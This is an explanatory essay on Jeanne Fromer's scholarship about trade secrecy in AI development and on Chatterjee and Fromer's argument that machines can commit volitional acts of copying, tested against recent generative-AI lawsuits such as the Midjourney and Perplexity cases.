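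Some developers have given up part of their secrecy. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Hrdy explains that AI companies treat a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as trade secrets unless they release them. OpenAI has released the weights of one model but not those of its other ChatGPT models, and Meta has released some for its Llama models. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it privately and adapt it, which is the kind of follow-on innovation that Fromer wanted to protect. A rival airline could start with one of these models, but it would still lack the first airline's recorded calls. Weights are a little like the old object code, because people can use them without being able to read how they work, and a developer can release them while keeping the training data secret.

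### Employees who change companies

Fromer's argument about employees was tested when Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI engineers and executives had reportedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. OpenAI's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI had not shown that OpenAI received or used any of its secrets.

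Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In some states a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects that theory, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary on the case, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

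xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that the engineer Xuechen Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the suit for good on June 15, 2026. She ruled that asking candidates about their past work is routine and does not imply that an employer wants confidential information, Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing and never worked for OpenAI.

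The rulings suggest that people who build AI systems can still take their general knowledge and skill to another company, at least in California. But the rulings do not preserve the knowledge of the customer-service agents these systems replace.

The case also raised a problem that Fromer had not discussed, which is that the complexity of models can make stolen secrets harder to trace. She had presented that complexity as an advantage for companies with secrets to keep. Sarah Tishler, of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that even if xAI had shown that OpenAI received its code, it would have struggled to prove that the code had influenced a particular model. Courts sometimes rely on indirect evidence instead. When the self-driving car company WeRide sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive, WeRide's expert said that nobody could have independently developed the competitor's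 technology in the ten weeks before the competitor demonstrated it. The court granted a preliminary injunction. Tishler doubts that such evidence will be as easy to interpret for AI models, because companies constantly release new capabilities.

That pace also counts against Fromer's prediction of slower innovation, though AI might have advanced even faster with less secrecy. Her observation that companies would rely more on trade secrecy has held up better. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said that AI companies were filing trade secret suits because of competition for engineers and because they had relatively little other intellectual property protection.

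### Disclosure in California

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has imposed a mild form of compulsory disclosure, requiring developers of publicly available AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) lists the topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law has no general exemption for open-weight models.

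The summaries can be vague. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A competitor could not reconstruct a data set from that, but xAI argues that even a partial account could show rivals what to collect. xAI has challenged the law as compelled speech and as an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, which help people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

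In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28.

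## Whether a machine can commit a volitional act of copying

A month after the article on trade secrets, Fromer published an essay on whether a machine can have the state of mind that the law requires for liability. Its first author was Mala Chatterjee, then a law and philosophy student at NYU and later a professor at Columbia Law School. *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (Chatterjee and Fromer, 2019) used copyright as its test case because courts had already considered copying by machines, and had mostly decided that a machine could not have the necessary state of mind. Chatterjee and Fromer thought the courts were mistaken. They argued that if a machine can evaluate a work before copying it, the company behind the machine might be liable for the copy, as it would be if an employee had made it.

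### The volitional act requirement

People can infringe a copyright without knowing it. The singer Michael Bolton lost a lawsuit for subconsciously copying an Isley Brothers song decades after it came out. If courts applied such a strict rule to computers, every company that passed along an infringing message would be liable for infringement.

A federal court in California faced this problem in the 1995 *Netcom* case. The Church of Scientology had sued a former minister, Dennis Erlich, for posting its texts to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. It also sued the internet companies, including Netcom, whose servers had automatically copied his messages. The court refused to hold Netcom directly liable, writing that "there should still be some element of volition or causation", which was missing when someone else merely used a company's system to make a copy.

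This led to the volitional act requirement, the rule in many US courts that a direct infringer must have committed a volitional act of copying. A company that avoids direct liability under this rule may still face secondary liability, or responsibility for another person's infringement.

In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), users uploaded CoStar's photographs to LoopNet's commercial real estate website. LoopNet's employees glanced at each picture before it appeared, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that LoopNet had not directly infringed. It called the employees' look "so cursory as to be insignificant". According to Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), a dissenting judge objected that the ruling gave online businesses far more protection than print publishers had.

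The Second Circuit went further in *Cartoon Network* (2008). A cable company let customers record programs on equipment the company kept and ran. The court held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy. It added that the case would have been different if the customer had asked an employee to make the copy, because an employee "volitionally operates the copying system" while a machine "automatically obeys commands".

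Chatterjee and Fromer tested this distinction by imagining an internet in which people replace the computers, copying whatever arrives and sending it on. Under *Cartoon Network*, each person would be copying volitionally, even though the network would work exactly as the automated one does.

Other courts ignored the requirement. In several search engine cases, they assumed that automatic copying was infringement unless it was fair use, a defense that permits some unauthorized copying. In *Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held a company liable for streaming broadcast television through thousands of small antennas, and the majority never mentioned volition. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the issue usually comes down to who selects the copyrighted content, the company or its customers.

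The Second Circuit confirmed in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019) that the volition requirement had survived *Aereo*. Polyvore's website let users clip pictures from other sites and combine them into collages, and BWP owned some of the photographs. The court revived BWP's claim of direct infringement because Polyvore's software might have made extra copies that no user had requested. The three judges each wrote an opinion on volition. Judge Jon Newman equated it with causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

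### Conscious and functional properties

Chatterjee and Fromer took their main distinction from the philosophy of mind. They began with John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person uses the rules to assemble answers that seem to come from a native speaker, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, cannot understand anything merely by running a program.

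Some critics reply that the whole system of person and rulebook understands Chinese. Others say that a program simulating a brain in enough detail would understand. Chatterjee and Fromer did not take sides. They needed only the point, which Searle granted, that the room could do what a Chinese speaker does, whether or not anything in it understands.

David Chalmers made the distinction explicit in *The Conscious Mind*. A mental state's functional properties are its causes and effects, and its conscious properties are what it feels like to have it. Pain, for example, has the functional properties of usually resulting from damage to the body and making people recoil or cry out, and the conscious property of hurting. Chalmers argued that one can conceive of a being with all the functional properties of a human mind but no experience.

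People normally have both kinds of property, so lawmakers have rarely had to say which kind a legal rule requires. Machines might have one without the other. Chatterjee and Fromer acknowledged that their distinction is not exhaustive, since it sets aside intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something.

### The argument

Chatterjee and Fromer first worked out what the volitional act requirement is for. In general, volition distinguishes an action from a movement such as a muscle spasm, and people are responsible for what they control. But copyright law requires control over the particular copy. If choosing to sell a copying technology were enough, the seller would be liable for whatever its customers copied, which would discourage technologies that also have valuable lawful uses. They therefore suggested that the requirement ensures whoever is liable had a chance to pause,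 evaluate the copy and decline to make it.

Chatterjee and Fromer then argued that none of this seems to require consciousness. If copyright law exists to provide incentives, as the utilitarian theory holds, responding correctly to an incentive should be enough, with or without feeling. They also pointed to the rule under which Bolton was held liable. If people can be liable without being aware that they are copying, it is hard to see why liability would require them to be aware of anything. They conceded that the two kinds of awareness differ, since Bolton was conscious but not aware that he was copying.

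They thought it debatable whether only a conscious being can bear responsibility, but this objection did not affect their case because the machine would not be the defendant. Employers are already liable for copies that employees make on the job, and nobody takes this to mean that the two share a mind.

Chatterjee and Fromer then considered which functions a machine would need for volition. An employee at a copier uses only a few human abilities, so the law presumably does not require all of them. They proposed requiring the ability to judge whether material is likely to be the kind copyright covers, and to refuse to copy it on that basis. A basic photocopier cannot do this, but they thought song-fetching bots and art-generating software "could readily possess volition in this sense".

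A stricter test would also require the machine to judge whether a copy was fair use. They thought such a machine was far off, relying on the law professor Dan Burk. That prediction has held up poorly, since chatbots now write fair use analyses on request, though a court might not accept them.

The appeal to incentives is weaker than it looks, because the law has to deter the company, which pays the damages and decides how to build the machine. That is a reason to ask whether the company could have prevented the copy at a reasonable cost, and a machine's ability to "choose" is at most evidence about that. *CoStar* also fits Chatterjee and Fromer's account poorly. LoopNet's employees could review and reject each photograph, yet the court found no volitional act by LoopNet. They discussed the case only in a footnote, saying it had "muddied the volition waters". The decision suggests that courts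 care about who started the copying as well as who could have stopped it.

### What the essay leaves open

Chatterjee and Fromer did not claim that any machine is or ever could be conscious, and they did not argue for making machines legal persons. They noted that machines have no money or rights, "at least, for the time being", so the business that creates or deploys the machine would pay. A customer who used the machine to infringe could also be liable, but might have no money to collect.

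They did not say which functions the law should ultimately require. They were inclined to doubt that the volitional act requirement was a good rule, but their claim was about how to apply it if courts keep it.

They also suggested, as a hypothesis for later work, that consciousness might matter where the law grants rights, as it does to authors, or punishes someone as a responsible agent, as in criminal law. Function might be enough where the law only protects other people from what the actor does. *The Phantom Agent*, a later article on AI and legal responsibility, goes further and treats intent as functional in criminal law too.

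### An image generator

In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose software makes images from written prompts. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one of their examples is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which produces an image resembling Disney's character.

Under *Cartoon Network*, the user would be the copier because the user gave the command. The same would probably be true under Scalia's test, because the user asked for Chewbacca by name. Chatterjee and Fromer would ask what the generator could do before it delivered the image. If it could recognize a protected character and refuse, as a human illustrator given the same order could, Midjourney would be liable as the illustrator's employer would be. In 2019, Chatterjee and Fromer anticipated a similar dispute, over software that learns from portraits and then produces one too close to a portrait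 in its training data.

The studios also allege that the generator can produce a protected character from a bare prompt that does not name one, according to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*. The case against the user is much weaker for such prompts because the user never chose the character.

The functional test could reward a company for building a generator that cannot recognize characters. Such a generator would resemble the photocopier, and its maker might avoid direct liability. A competitor that added a filter could become liable whenever the filter missed something. According to an early abstract of the essay, a machine's capacity to evaluate should count even if unused. Under that rule, a company would gain nothing by leaving its filter idle, but it could still avoid liability by never building one.

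Chatterjee and Fromer recognized that companies might "design around" liability. They asked, without settling on an answer, whether the law should require machines that can evaluate what they copy or require a person to review material first. They worried that human review would defeat the purpose of automation.

### Volition as causation

When Chatterjee and Fromer quoted the key sentence from *Netcom*, they replaced the words "or causation" with an ellipsis. Those words support a rival reading, under which courts decide whether the company was the proximate cause of the copy, meaning a cause close enough to justify liability. In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Goranin traces how courts developed the volition requirement along these lines and explains it as a response to a harsh rule that treats even temporary storage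 in a computer's working memory as copying.

Goranin considers how well the traditional comparisons with copy shops and photocopiers fit generative AI. A shop whose clerk copies a book on request makes the copy, while a shop that lets customers use a photocopier generally does not. An image generator is harder to classify because the customer operates it but does not supply the picture. Goranin proposes a jury instruction for such cases and examines how a developer's precautions might count. He thinks the volitional-act requirement can help courts frame a case but cannot decide one alone.

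Chatterjee and Fromer knew the causation reading from Newman's opinion in *Polyvore* and called it "ultimately equivalent" to their own. In their view, a company can be the proximate cause only by acting, and something counts as its action only if a volitional state of the company or its machine produced it.

But the two readings can give different answers. Suppose a generator has no filter and its design makes it likely to produce Chewbacca from a vague prompt. Its maker could be the proximate cause of the image even though the machine had no ability to choose. Now suppose a generator has a good filter and a user spends hours tricking it. The machine could still evaluate prompts and refuse them, so it might count as volitional, while a court looking for the cause might blame the user. The causation reading avoids rewarding companies that leave out filters, and it does not require a court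 to decide anything about a machine's mind.

Critics of the volitional act requirement also favor looking at causation. Copyhype argues that volition is at best an unnecessary synonym for proximate cause and at worst a test of who pressed the button. It argues that courts should apply ordinary causation principles and accept that a copy can have more than one responsible cause. A 2025 article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society* also suggests that the language of causation may have advantages in AI cases, where whatever "presses the button" may not be a person.

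### Generative AI in court

Courts have allowed claims over AI outputs to proceed, but it is hard to find a ruling that decides whether a generative AI company meets the volitional act requirement. In April 2025, a federal court in New York let newspapers pursue claims that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to users' infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). That November, another judge refused to dismiss a direct infringement claim over the AI company Cohere's summaries of news articles, as Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports that in December the court in the OpenAI litigation confirmed that plaintiffs can base a claim on infringing outputs.

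In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* made it harder to hold companies liable for their users' infringement. Hayes and Dunn, in *Knew It But Didn't Stop It*, explain that an internet provider is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, meaning that it actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. If courts extend this rule to AI companies and also treat users as the only volitional actors, copyright owners may often be able to sue only the users. Chatterjee and Fromer favored direct liability in 2019, partly because they found the standards for secondary liability "relatively mystifying".

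Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has relied most directly on the requirement. In November 2025 it argued that users, not Perplexity, engage in volitional conduct when they extract text belonging to Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). In February 2026 it made the same argument against *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, and combined it with one about causation. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes the company as calling "highly atypical, litigation-driven 'user' behavior" the "proximate cause".

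The newspapers responded in May that Perplexity cannot blame users for what its own system produces, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Perplexity has since raised a similar defense against CNN.

Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* points out that Perplexity's system has a more complicated chain of causes than the recorder in *Cartoon Network*. The cable customer chose a program and pressed record. Perplexity allegedly collected the articles, indexed them, loaded the text into memory and generated an answer, and each step reflects a design choice. Someone who asks about the news may not have asked for a copy of any particular article. Perplexity's argument is stronger if, as it says, only unusual prompts make the system reproduce the newspapers' text.

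The studios suing Midjourney claim that Midjourney itself makes the infringing images, but they also plead secondary infringement in case the court decides that users are the "volitional actors", as Sterne Kessler notes. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on claims of contributory infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

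### Fromer's later record on generative AI

No article, talk or interview by Fromer on generative AI since 2022 was found, nor were any passages on AI authorship or training from the latest edition of her copyright casebook. Her position on whether companies may train models on copyrighted works is therefore unclear.

Fromer may have expressed a view in an amicus brief in the OpenAI copyright litigation, but it is not clear whether she signed one. Amicus briefs are arguments from people and groups outside the lawsuit. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither side.
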